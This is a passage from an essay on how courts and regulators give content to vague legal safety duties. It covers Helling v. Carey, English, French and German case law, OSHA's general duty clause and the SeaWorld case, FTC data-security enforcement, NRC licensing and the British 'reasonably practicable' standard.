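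In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court set a required precaution in medicine, the field that Holmes had singled out as poorly suited to rules. Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists about her contact lenses since 1959. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision and much of the rest. The doctor thought the disease had probably begun at least ten years earlier.

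Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had it, compared with two or three in 100 people over 40. Custom normally decides what a doctor must do, so the jury found for the defendants. All nine justices voted to reverse. Six of them quoted Hand's *T. J. Hooper* opinion that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting precautions, and held as a matter of law that reasonable care required the pressure test. They sent the case back only to determine damages.

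The majority described the test as harmless and relatively inexpensive but never priced it. Doctors would have to test 25,000 young patients to find one with the disease. If each test cost $10, to take an illustrative figure, finding one case would cost $250,000, not counting follow-up tests on people whose high pressure turned out to be harmless. That might have been worth paying to save a young woman's sight, or the money might have done more good elsewhere in medicine, but the justices had no evidence on which to compare the two. They also knew that Helling had the disease, and hindsight affects judges much as it affects jurors.

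Justice Robert Utter, in a concurrence joined by two colleagues, was uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had done what their profession prescribed. He would have made them pay without any finding of fault, reasoning that they could have prevented the loss with a simple test and that an innocent patient should not have to bear it.

Washington's legislators reacted to *Helling* within about a year. Their bill was meant to restore the earlier standard, according to a House committee report quoted in Peizer (1975), *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*. The resulting statute required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer predicted that *Helling* would still have some force, by giving laypeople a larger part in deciding what doctors must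 do.

According to Lexplug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief*, the Washington Supreme Court held in 1979 that a doctor could still be negligent for omitting a simple, risk-free test that the profession did not customarily give. By then the legislature had passed another malpractice statute, which referred to a "reasonably prudent" provider. In 1983, according to Lexplug's *Harris v. Groth*, the court inferred from the choice of those words over "average practitioner" that legislators had meant to adopt the principle of *Helling*, so professional custom was only evidence of what was prudent. The patient in that case still lost, partly because her lawyers' proposed jury instruction was too broad.

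So the principle that custom does not settle the matter survived, but juries were to apply it. In *Gates* the patient's lawyers had asked for an instruction telling jurors to consider a test's cost, difficulty, risk and reliability, which is close to the Hand formula. The effect of *Helling* on doctors is disputed. Optometric Management's *top triggers for malpractice suits* ranks it among the two cases that did most to change the standard of eye care. But a survey of ophthalmologists that Jerry Wiley published in 1981 found that many had been testing younger patients before the decision. If so, the custom the court condemned was less settled than the trial testimony suggested.

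### Taking the question away from the jury

American judges today seldom announce a required precaution, as the *Helling* majority did. More often they stop a claim from reaching the jury, which they can do at several stages. On a motion for summary judgment before trial, a judge decides the claim if no important fact is in dispute and the law clearly favours one side. Once the evidence is in, the judge can decide the claim for one side if no reasonable jury could find for the other.

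Under section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the 2010 summary of negligence law, the jury decides what the defendant did and whether the conduct lacked reasonable care whenever reasonable minds can differ on those questions. This applies Cardozo's test in *Pokora* to everyone. Claims under a general duty often survive the test. In one Washington case, the trial judge dismissed claims that Tom Reinland had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity but did not dismiss the ordinary negligence claim.

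A ruling that conduct was plainly careful can guide later cases with similar facts, but a refusal to rule means only that there will be a trial. Precedents about breach therefore come mostly from easy cases, and a firm whose conduct is debatable finds few that apply.

Judges have a broader power over the question of duty, because a ruling that no duty existed ends the case and can protect everyone in the same position. Section 7 of the *Restatement* makes such rulings exceptional. Under the wording quoted in Geistfeld (2009), a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care", and a court may depart from this only by identifying a class of cases and "an articulated countervailing principle or policy" that justifies the exception.

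That requirement is meant to stop judges from deciding breach under the label of duty. In many states, duty depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which depends on the facts of the case, so a judge has to weigh evidence that the jury will weigh again. Steenson (2023) calls this an "impossible position" for trial courts and illustrates it with a Texas suit over an assault at an apartment complex. Under the *Restatement*, the jury considers foreseeability as part of breach.

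California's Supreme Court distinguished questions for judges from questions for juries in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), one of the decisions Steenson cites. A truck driver had parked beside a freeway to eat, and a motorist who veered off the road hit the truck and died. The jury put 90 per cent of the blame on the motorist and 10 per cent on the grocery company that employed the truck driver. An appeal court ruled that the company owed the motorist no duty. The Supreme Court restored the verdict because a no-duty ruling would have excused every driver who stopped beside a freeway, for whatever reason and however dangerously. The jury had to decide whether stopping there for a snack was careless.

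Rulings on duty can be slow to correct. In *S.A.H. v. State of Washington*, a Washington Supreme Court case, former foster children accused the state of failing to protect them from abusive foster parents. The trial judge dismissed claims about the period before their adoption only after hearing all the evidence, and an appeal court then held that the state had owed them a duty. By then the parties had paid for a trial that did not decide whether the state had met that duty.

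The American arrangement adapts well, since each new jury can take account of new technology without overruling earlier decisions. A judge can give a firm the most predictability by ruling that it has no duty, but then negligence law requires nothing of the firm. A judge cannot use such a ruling to require a moderate precaution.

### English judges and their reasons

In 1933 Parliament let English judges refuse a jury in most civil cases, and since the 1960s judges have heard nearly all injury suits alone. Judges have to explain their decisions, and those explanations might have developed into Holmes's fixed rules if the House of Lords had not prevented it in *Haynes v Qualcast (Wolverhampton) Ltd* (1959), usually cited as *Qualcast v Haynes*.

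Whether an employer has taken reasonable care is a question of fact, even when a judge decides it, so the decision sets no precedent. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held this in the case of Haynes, a metal moulder whose ladle slipped and splashed molten metal on his left foot. His employers had protective spats available but had never told him to wear them, though he had been a moulder all his working life and knew the danger as well as anyone. The county court judge put three-quarters of the blame on Haynes but still found the employers negligent, because he thought earlier decisions about other workmen obliged him to. The House of Lords held that they did not.

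Lord Somervell warned that if every judge's explanation of why a precaution was or was not necessary became law, lawyers would cite hundreds of them in each case, and the system of precedent would "die from a surfeit of authorities". The House of Lords repeated the point within three months in *Cavanagh v Ulster Weaving Co. Ltd* (1959), a case from Northern Ireland, where juries still heard such claims.

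English judges make binding law about how demanding the standard is. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a skilled and experienced one, even in a suit by her own instructor, and that applies to all learners. Whether a particular learner braked too late remains a question of fact. Lawyers can read the reasons in earlier cases as a guide to how judges think, and appeal judges can correct a trial judge whose reasoning fails, which is hard to do when a jury gives no reasons. Losing parties also learn which precaution they should have taken. But a second employer with the same equipment and a similar accident cannot be sure of the same result. Relatively few injury judgments have appeared in the law reports since about 1970, so there is little published guidance.

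### France: one court reviews what counts as fault

France has no civil juries. Article 1240 of the Civil Code (article 1382 until 2016) requires anyone whose fault harms another person to repair the harm, and article 1241 extends this to carelessness. Neither article lists any precautions. Trial judges and then appeal judges find the facts, and the highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, accepts those findings. But it treats whether such facts amount to fault as a question of law. If it disagrees, it quashes the decision and normally sends the case to a different court.

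The best-known example concerns a history book rather than safety. A physics professor wrote a history of wireless telegraphy that left out Édouard Branly's work, and an appeal court found no fault because he had not acted from malice. In 1951 the Cour de cassation quashed that decision, reasoning that a historian's omission could be a fault without any intent to harm. In England, an equivalent finding about reasonable care would not have been binding in other cases.

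The court can specify a safety duty for the whole country in this way without waiting for Parliament, and it has changed the standard twice. On 28 February 2002, in a group of asbestos cases, it held that employers owe their workers an obligation to achieve safety. It also held that a breach is "inexcusable", which raises the worker's compensation, if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary measures. In 2015, in a case about an Air France employee, it accepted that employers meet their obligation if they prove they took all the measures the Labour Code requires.

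This has limits. Article 5 of the Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules, so the Cour de cassation's rulings don't formally bind lower courts, which follow them because it can quash their decisions. Its judgments are also short, and a formula such as "the necessary measures" leaves an engineer to work out most of what the duty requires. A final answer takes years. A lorry overturned and injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur, in 1925, and the court's full bench did not rule on the law until 1930.

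The court held in that ruling that whoever has custody of a thing is responsible for the harm it does, and cannot escape liability by proving that he was not at fault. It therefore did not have to specify what care required. A 1985 statute likewise removed most questions of fault from road accidents involving motor vehicles. Victims and insurers can predict the outcome far better under such rules, but nobody learns what a careful lorry driver should have done.

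### Germany: safety duties built case by case

German judges have come closest to what Holmes predicted. Section 823 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for unlawfully and negligently injuring someone's life, body, health or property. Section 276 defines negligence as failing to take the care that dealings with others require. The courts have developed these brief provisions into the *Verkehrspflichten*, specific duties to protect others from dangers that one creates or controls. The duties began with cases in 1902 and 1903 about a rotten tree that fell on a public road and public steps that a town had left covered in snow.

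In Germany, anyone responsible for a source of danger must take the precautions that a sensible and cautious person would consider necessary and sufficient, but need not guard against every conceivable accident. The scope of the duty is a question of law, so the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, can review it. Because disputes over icy pavements come up every winter, judges have developed rules detailed enough for homeowners and insurers to act on. The duty to clear or grit starts with the morning traffic and ends in the evening. In 2012 the court confirmed that the duty normally arises only when surfaces are generally icy, not when there is a single icy patch.

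Following an industry's custom is no defence, because section 276 refers to the care required, not the care usually taken. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered a BMW whose side airbags had gone off while the driver was avoiding an oncoming vehicle on a rough road. It held that a car maker must adopt the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible when the car goes on sale, provided they are reasonable given the danger and the cost. Courts wrote both this rule and the one on clearing ice, but only the ice rule is specific, giving homeowners an hour to start. A manufacturer still has to work out what the latest science makes possible, and after an accident a judge with a court-appointed expert may disagree.

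Holmes's concession explains the difference. German judges have heard thousands of cases about falls on ice and very few about faulty airbag sensors. Treating the duty as a question of law lets them apply their experience to the ice cases, but it doesn't make up for their lack of experience with airbag sensors.

### Who fills in the "state of science and technology"

German legislators have put the same phrase into statutes that apply before any accident. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, officials may license a nuclear plant only if the operator has taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires, but the Act does not list those precautions. In the 1970s a farmer living near Kalkar challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. An administrative court in Münster doubted that Parliament could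 leave such a serious matter so open and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The Constitutional Court upheld the Act on 8 August 1978. It held that Parliament must decide the essential questions itself, and had done so by permitting nuclear power under a strict safety standard. The judges then compared three phrases that German statutes use for technical safety.

| Phrase in the statute | What officials and judges have to establish |
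|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept |
| State of technology | What the most advanced methods can do, even if most practitioners have not adopted them |
| State of science and technology | What the latest scientific knowledge considers necessary, even if engineers cannot yet do it |

Under the strictest phrase, officials must refuse the licence if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot provide. The court considered the open wording an advantage, because a list of precautions fixed in 1959, when Parliament passed the Act, would have tied safety to what was known that year. The judges thought that constant adaptation protected life and health better. They also held that once experts can practically rule out an accident, citizens have to accept the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of human knowledge.

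The decision left open how closely judges should check the officials' reading of the science. The Federal Administrative Court answered that question on 19 December 1985, in a case about a plant planned at Wyhl, in the south-west. A court in Freiburg had cancelled the licence in 1977 because the design lacked a shell to contain a burst reactor vessel, and an appeal court had reinstated it in 1982 after hearing extensive expert evidence. The federal court upheld the licence and held that the Act makes the executive responsible for investigating and assessing the risk, including choosing between competing scientific views. Judges may ask whether officials investigated enough and avoided arbitrary assumptions, but may not substitute their own assessment. Within limits, they must also accept the ministry's technical guidelines, which spell out what the statute requires.

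This deference is an exception in German law, where administrative judges normally decide for themselves what an undefined term in a statute means. There is good reason for it, since the Freiburg judges had in effect redesigned a reactor with less expertise than the officials they overruled and no responsibility for the rest of the plant. But deference also protects a bad assessment if officials have documented it properly, and people living nearby lose much of their chance of an independent review of its substance.

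It did not make anything quicker either. Officials issued the first Wyhl licence in January 1975, and the final judgment came almost eleven years later. By then the plant's backers had lost interest, and it was never built. The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never ran, and the government abandoned it in 1991.

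## How regulators give an undefined duty its content

The officials who licensed the Wyhl reactor decided what a vague phrase required of that plant before it could hurt anyone. Besides granting or refusing permission, a regulator can write binding rules, publish guidance, or bring cases against individual firms. American agencies use all four methods, often using several under the same statute.

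### Writing binding rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the U.S. Department of Labor issue rules that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. The Act calls these rules standards, although most are detailed. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes them. OSHA gathers evidence about a hazard, publishes a proposal, takes comments, holds hearings and issues a final rule with its reasons. Employers and unions can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court.

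A rule that survives legal challenge binds every employer it covers and is easy for inspectors to enforce. After visiting SeaWorld's marine park in Orlando, Florida, in 2010, OSHA cited the company for two stairways that lacked railings on each side and proposed a $5,000 penalty, according to OSHRC's *SeaWorld of Florida LLC*. A rule required the railings, so nobody had to decide what a careful park would have done about its stairs.

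OSHA finishes few such rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 58 significant OSHA rules between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. Court rulings caused some of the delay. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk. In 1989 OSHA tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule, but an appeals court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA had not proved the risk of each substance. Most of the chemical limits OSHA enforces still date from 1971.

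The Environmental Protection Agency did worse under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency spent ten years on a rule banning most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. Two years later, an appeals court struck down most of the rule, finding that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. By the time Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, the agency had restricted only five of the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market. In 2024 it banned the last form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

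A well-known hazard can go without a rule for decades, as workplace heat has. Government scientists recommended a heat rule in 1972. OSHA proposed one in 2024 and held hearings in the summer of 2025. In March 2026, sixteen Republican senators wrote to the labor secretary objecting to its temperature triggers, written safety plans and other provisions. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, March 13, 2026* (2026) called the next step hard to predict.

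Rules also become outdated. Mondaq's *ABA OSHA Midwinter Meeting* summarises a lawyers' conference where speakers said that OSHA's rules on shutting off machines during repairs are designed for simple machinery and fit poorly with modern robots and electronic safety controls. Holmes had made the same objection to fixed rules for medicine.

### Publishing guidance

An agency doesn't need a comment period to publish guidance on how it understands a duty, so guidance can appear within weeks. It is not formally binding, and in the United States it has less legal weight than an approved code of practice has in Britain. Firms follow it anyway, because doing what the regulator suggests is usually cheaper than arguing with an inspector.

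According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Navigating The New Public Health Environment* (2026), American employers have relied on guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for about 50 years. OSHA itself deferred to the CDC on infections from tuberculosis to COVID-19. For chemicals, employers looked to the exposure levels recommended by NIOSH, the CDC's research institute for workplace safety. These levels partly made up for OSHA's outdated limits.

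Guidance is only as good as the institution behind it, and a new administration can withdraw or neglect that guidance. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, relayed reports that up to 85 per cent of NIOSH's staff left in 2025. The firm asked whether following CDC advice would still protect workers and satisfy OSHA. Congress maintained NIOSH's funding, which a letter from the Workplace EHS Coalition (2026) puts at $366.8 million for 2026. But an employer that had built its safety programme around the institute's advice could no longer be sure that anyone was updating that advice.

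### Bringing cases: the general duty clause

For hazards that no rule covers, the 1970 Act imposes an undefined duty on each employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses this general duty clause for heat, workplace violence and injuries from repetitive work. It can act before anyone is injured, although an accident often prompts the inspection.

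The leading case on the duty's meaning arose from a death on a building site. O. C. Smith, a foreman for the National Realty and Construction Company, was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him. The company had an oral policy against such rides, and a supervisor had stopped the four or five workers he had seen taking them in the previous two years, according to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside the company's safety citation because the government had not shown what more the company could feasibly have done. The court reasoned that Congress meant the duty to be achievable, so employers have to exclude only preventable hazards.

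From that decision, courts derived four elements that the government must prove:

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
4. A feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The fourth element requires OSHA to name the precaution the employer failed to take, as a claimant's lawyer does in a negligence suit. The second element is more lenient to employers than negligence law, which matters most for new technologies. The clause doesn't cover a danger that neither the firm nor its industry has recognised, even if a careful firm could easily have discovered it.

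### Killer whales at SeaWorld

The hardest application of the four elements came from the same 2010 inspection as the stair railings. On February 24 of that year, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show, and she drowned. Tilikum had also killed a trainer in Canada in 1991. No OSHA rule covered work with killer whales, so OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. As a precaution, it called for a physical barrier between trainers and Tilikum, and barriers or equivalent protection for work with the other whales. It called the violation wilful and proposed a $70,000 penalty. After a nine-day hearing, an administrative law judge, an official who decides cases inside an agency, agreed with OSHA about the hazard and the precaution but found that the violation was not wilful. He cut the penalty to $7,000 and limited his order to performances.

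In the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), two of three judges upheld the order. SeaWorld argued that its training had brought the danger under control and no recognised hazard remained. Judge Judith Rogers treated the same programme as evidence against the company. SeaWorld had special rules for Tilikum, managers had repeatedly urged caution, and its incident reports described whales that attacked without the warning signs trainers had learned to look for. These records helped prove the case against SeaWorld, as written cost-benefit analyses had against car makers. SeaWorld had already put distance or barriers between trainers and Tilikum after the death, which helped show that the similar measures it now had to take with its other whales were feasible.

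SeaWorld also argued that it had no fair notice of what the clause required, noting that California's regulator had issued no citation after a whale dragged a trainer underwater in San Diego. Rogers answered that the company could have anticipated that the clause would require measures it had applied after other incidents. The California report had also warned that only ending work in the water could guarantee trainers' safety.

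Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the U.S. Supreme Court, dissented. He saw the central question as "Who decides?" and thought it should not be the Labor Department. Under an earlier ruling, the government could not treat the normal activities of a dangerous industry as a recognised hazard, and SeaWorld's business was selling close contact with whales. The department had said it had no power to ban tackling in football or speeding in motor races, and Kavanaugh saw no principled difference between those sports and whale shows. He also doubted that the Congress of 1970 meant such vague words to let officials redesign sports and entertainment.

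Kavanaugh, dissenting, would have left the decision to the industry, legislators, state regulators and accident law. Accident law is a weak substitute, because workers' compensation schemes normally bar employees from suing their own employer for negligence. His comparison with football is stronger. The majority replied only that SeaWorld had not raised the comparison early enough and that a court reviewing one citation need not rule on other industries. That is a fair answer, but it means that four years of litigation settled what SeaWorld owed its trainers during shows and gave other entertainment businesses much less guidance.

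Other courts have said explicitly that a citation decides little beyond the case at hand. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld a general duty citation against a Nevada plant where burning titanium dust had killed a worker. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the court said it was not determining "as to a matter of law" what counts as a recognised hazard. Its finding concerned one defendant's conduct, as did the jury's verdict on Stanko's driving.

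### Narrowing the clause

Eleven years after Kavanaugh's dissent, the Labor Department adopted his position. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), a rule proposed on July 1, would bar citations for risks that are "integral to the essential function" of a professional or performance-based occupation and that an employer cannot eliminate without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA relied on recent U.S. Supreme Court rulings that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance.

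OSHA's proposal would replace one vague test with another. OSHA did not define the key terms and asked the public which of them needed definitions. In 2014, judges disagreed about whether contact with a whale is essential to a whale show. OSHA estimated that the proposal would affect about 514 employers, assuming that 1 per cent of entertainers and athletes, and 0.5 per cent of some other groups, do work of this kind, and that each affected employer has three such workers. Its alternative estimates range from 154 to 1,541 employers.

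OSHA moved the comment deadline from September 2 to November 1, 2025. Lawyers at the American Bar Association's workplace safety conference in early 2026 still described the change as a proposal, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* (2026).

### A review body without a quorum

Employers who dispute a citation go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of OSHA. An administrative law judge hears the case first, and any of the commission's three members can then call it up for review. If none does, as happened in SeaWorld's case, the judge's decision is final for the parties but does not bind the commission in later cases. The commission's own decisions can guide later cases.

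Few disputes even reach a hearing. OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) records 1,753 cases closed in fiscal 2025, only 23 of them after a hearing. Most of the rest ended without a reasoned decision about what the employer should have done, so other firms could learn little from them.

The upper level has stopped deciding cases. The last commissioner's term ended in April 2025, and the commission had no members until Jonathan Snare joined in November. He cannot issue decisions alone, because the law requires a quorum of two. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025) reported at least 30 stalled cases. OSHRC (2025) had announced no second member by August 2026. OSHRC calculated that it had lacked its full three members more than 75 per cent of the time over five years.

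When the commission does decide a case, it may find that OSHA has not proved it. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* describes a case in which OSHA cited an employer under the clause after a 60-year-old roofer died of complications from heat stroke in August 2012. Six and a half years later, the commission overturned the citation. The heat index that day had not reached the "caution" level on a National Weather Service chart, and OSHA had not shown that the work was strenuous or the exposure to high heat prolonged. With no heat rule to apply, the commission used the chart as a partial substitute.

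### "Reasonable" data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has defined companies' duty to take reasonable care of customers' data almost entirely by bringing cases. It brings them under a statute that forbids "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is close to the Hand formula, but it also requires that consumers could not reasonably have protected themselves.

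The FTC rarely writes general rules under this provision because in 1975 Congress required extra procedures for such rules. The administrative law scholar Jeffrey Lubbers found in 2015 that rules made under those procedures had taken more than five years on average. The FTC has instead sued companies, settled with most of them, and published the settlements along with general advice to business.

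The hotel group Wyndham challenged this approach after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the details of more than 600,000 payment cards. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had left card data unencrypted, used easily guessed passwords and failed to put firewalls in obvious places. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never said which security measures the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and that modest notice was enough because the law was civil and regulated business. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company that hackers had already broken into twice could hardly claim it had no warning. It added that a 2007 FTC guidebook and the agency's earlier complaints could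 have helped Wyndham see what the agency expected.

The FTC lost when it wrote the same vagueness into an order. LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, exposed a file on about 9,300 patients because an employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court assumed for argument's sake that the laboratory's carelessness was unfair, but threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do. The court reasoned that if the two sides' experts disagreed at a later hearing about whether LabMD had to take a particular measure, nothing in the order would help the judge decide who was right.

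The two decisions are consistent. A company that breaks an FTC order faces penalties, so the agency has to have specified the duty by that stage. If the order only repeats the word "reasonable", the judge enforcing it has to specify the duty instead. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, with requirements such as annual staff training, access controls and encryption. Each order binds only the company named in it, although lawyers for other companies study them for clues to what the FTC expects.

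Agencies may also run into trouble when they use a single case to set a general rule. In March 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a policy on union elections that the National Labor Relations Board had announced while deciding one dispute. The court called it "rulemaking under the guise of an adjudication" because the board did not need the policy to settle that dispute. The ruling applies in only one group of states and did not concern safety, but a safety regulator that used one accident to announce duties for a whole industry would face the same objection.

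### Permission in advance

A licensing regime puts the burden of showing safety on the firm. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a phrase Congress never defined. The applicant submits a detailed safety analysis, NRC engineers question it, and the company pays for their time by the hour. A successful applicant receives a licence with conditions that bind that plant.

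The NRC has not defined adequate protection either. It presumes that a plant meeting its regulations is adequately safe, but it can demand more when it learns of a new danger. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it asks for safety beyond that level. Two years later the same court held that the NRC could use technical judgment to decide case by case what the phrase requires, without first adopting a formula.

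After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded what "adequate protection" required without any change in the statute. A year later it ordered every American plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool during a long loss of power, using portable pumps and generators. Because the NRC declared this necessary for adequate protection, it did not have to show that the equipment was worth its cost. It did not issue the corresponding permanent rule until 2019, and the commissioners voted three to two to remove a requirement that plants protect themselves against the floods and earthquakes projected in updated estimates.

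Licensing deals with danger earliest, but it is slow, and the harm from refusing or delaying a licence is hard to see. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors and received it in 2012. An accident at a licensed plant draws more attention than the absence of a safe plant that was never built, so officials have reason to ask for one more study. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. A deadline reduces delay, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough.

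### Expertise, capture and changes of government

Unlike juries, regulators can employ specialists for decades, study near misses as well as accidents, and tell a whole industry what to do before anyone dies. OSHA's supporters also point to the fall in workplace deaths. Mondaq's *OSHA Changes Over The Past Half-Century* reports that 38 American workers a day died on the job in 1970 and 15 a day in 2023. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as jobs moved from factories and mines to offices, so the figures do not show how much OSHA contributed.

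Long contact with an industry also makes regulators prone to capture, meaning they come to serve the companies they oversee. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima used the term, and found that the nuclear regulator and the plant's owner, Tepco, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. It also found that the regulator had not made Tepco prepare for one. The ministry that housed the regulator also promoted nuclear power. Jurors have no such ties, but they would have heard about the risk only after the disaster.

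Expertise also depends on budgets. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows 72 staff working on rules in fiscal 2025 and 48 in 2026, and requests 44 for 2027. Enforcement staff would fall from 1,271 in 2025 to 1,072 in 2027. OSHA carried out 34,696 inspections in fiscal 2024 and expected to carry out 20,855 in 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) predicts that Congress will scrutinise both agencies' budgets more closely after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but the president will still run the agencies.

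A change of government can reverse a regulator's specification of a duty even when the facts are the same. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA’s Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) reports that on the day OSHA proposed to narrow the general duty clause, it published 24 other proposed rules and one final rule meant to reduce regulation. An executive order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules or guidance documents for repeal whenever they issue a new one.

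Agencies with members from both parties used to be somewhat insulated from this. Trump dismissed a member of the NRC in June 2025, and his dismissal of an FTC commissioner led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. A federal court in Texas has since relied on that ruling to hold that Congress cannot protect members of the labor board from removal, according to Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments For July 2026* (2026).

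The slow process of making a rule also protects it somewhat from reversal, because an agency normally has to go through the same steps to repeal a rule as to adopt one. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not given adequate reasons for cancelling a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts two years earlier. But a new administration can withdraw guidance or change enforcement priorities within weeks, and a firm that relied on either may have no way to object.

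## British workplace safety law, where regulator, judge and jury share one duty

British employers have worked under one vague safety duty for more than fifty years. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to anyone else their business may endanger, such as passers-by and other firms' workers. Breaking either duty is a crime. Companies face unlimited fines, and since a 2008 statute individuals can go to prison. Montana's speed law was struck down for wording no vaguer than this, but British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The courts and the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), have had to make the words workable.

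### Why Parliament preferred a general duty

Before 1974, Parliament dealt with dangerous work one industry at a time. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, quotes the economist Sidney Webb's complaint that each new statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, then head of the National Coal Board, to lead a review of the whole system. His committee reported in 1972, and History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* collects its criticisms. The committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, and concluded that Britain had "too much law of the wrong type". Officials took five years on average to turn the first draft of a factory regulation into law, and once took fifteen.

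The committee thought that having so much law did harm. According to *Self‐regulation and Health and Safety*, it argued that detailed rules encouraged firms to rely on the state instead of taking responsibility themselves. Rules about particular machines also did little about poor training or badly planned work, and usually dealt with past accidents.

Supporters of reform also pointed to the shortage of inspectors. In a 1973 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Safety and Health at Work*, a member of the House of Lords cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about one for every 310. The speaker concluded that the risk of getting caught was too small to be the only motive for safety, and that industry should do more to regulate itself. But the shortage could also be an argument for specific rules, because an inspector can see in a minute that a machine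 lacks a compulsory guard, but needs much longer to judge whether some unlisted precaution was reasonably practicable.

The Act still lets ministers make detailed regulations, and they have made many, so the general duty mostly matters where no regulation applies or where complying with one leaves a danger in place.

### The gross disproportion test

The phrase "reasonably practicable" comes from older mining and factory law, and its best-known explanation is in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner's widow sued after a rock fall in an underground roadway killed her husband. A 1911 statute required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion"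 between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board could not show that, and the widow won.

This is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a firm may omit any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose that 100 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and that a new guard would halve it. The guard would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, or one every 200 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £10,000 a year. A firm applying the Hand formula could refuse a guard that cost £15,000 a year, but *Edwards* would probably require the firm to buy it. Neither test would require a guard that cost £500,000 a year.

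The answer is uncertain between those figures, because no court has said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance on this and treats *Edwards* as the key case. During the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that firms should have to spend up to three times the benefit to reduce risks to workers, and up to ten times to reduce high risks to the public. The firm in the example would have to pay up to £30,000 under the factor for workers.

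### Regulations, codes and risk limits

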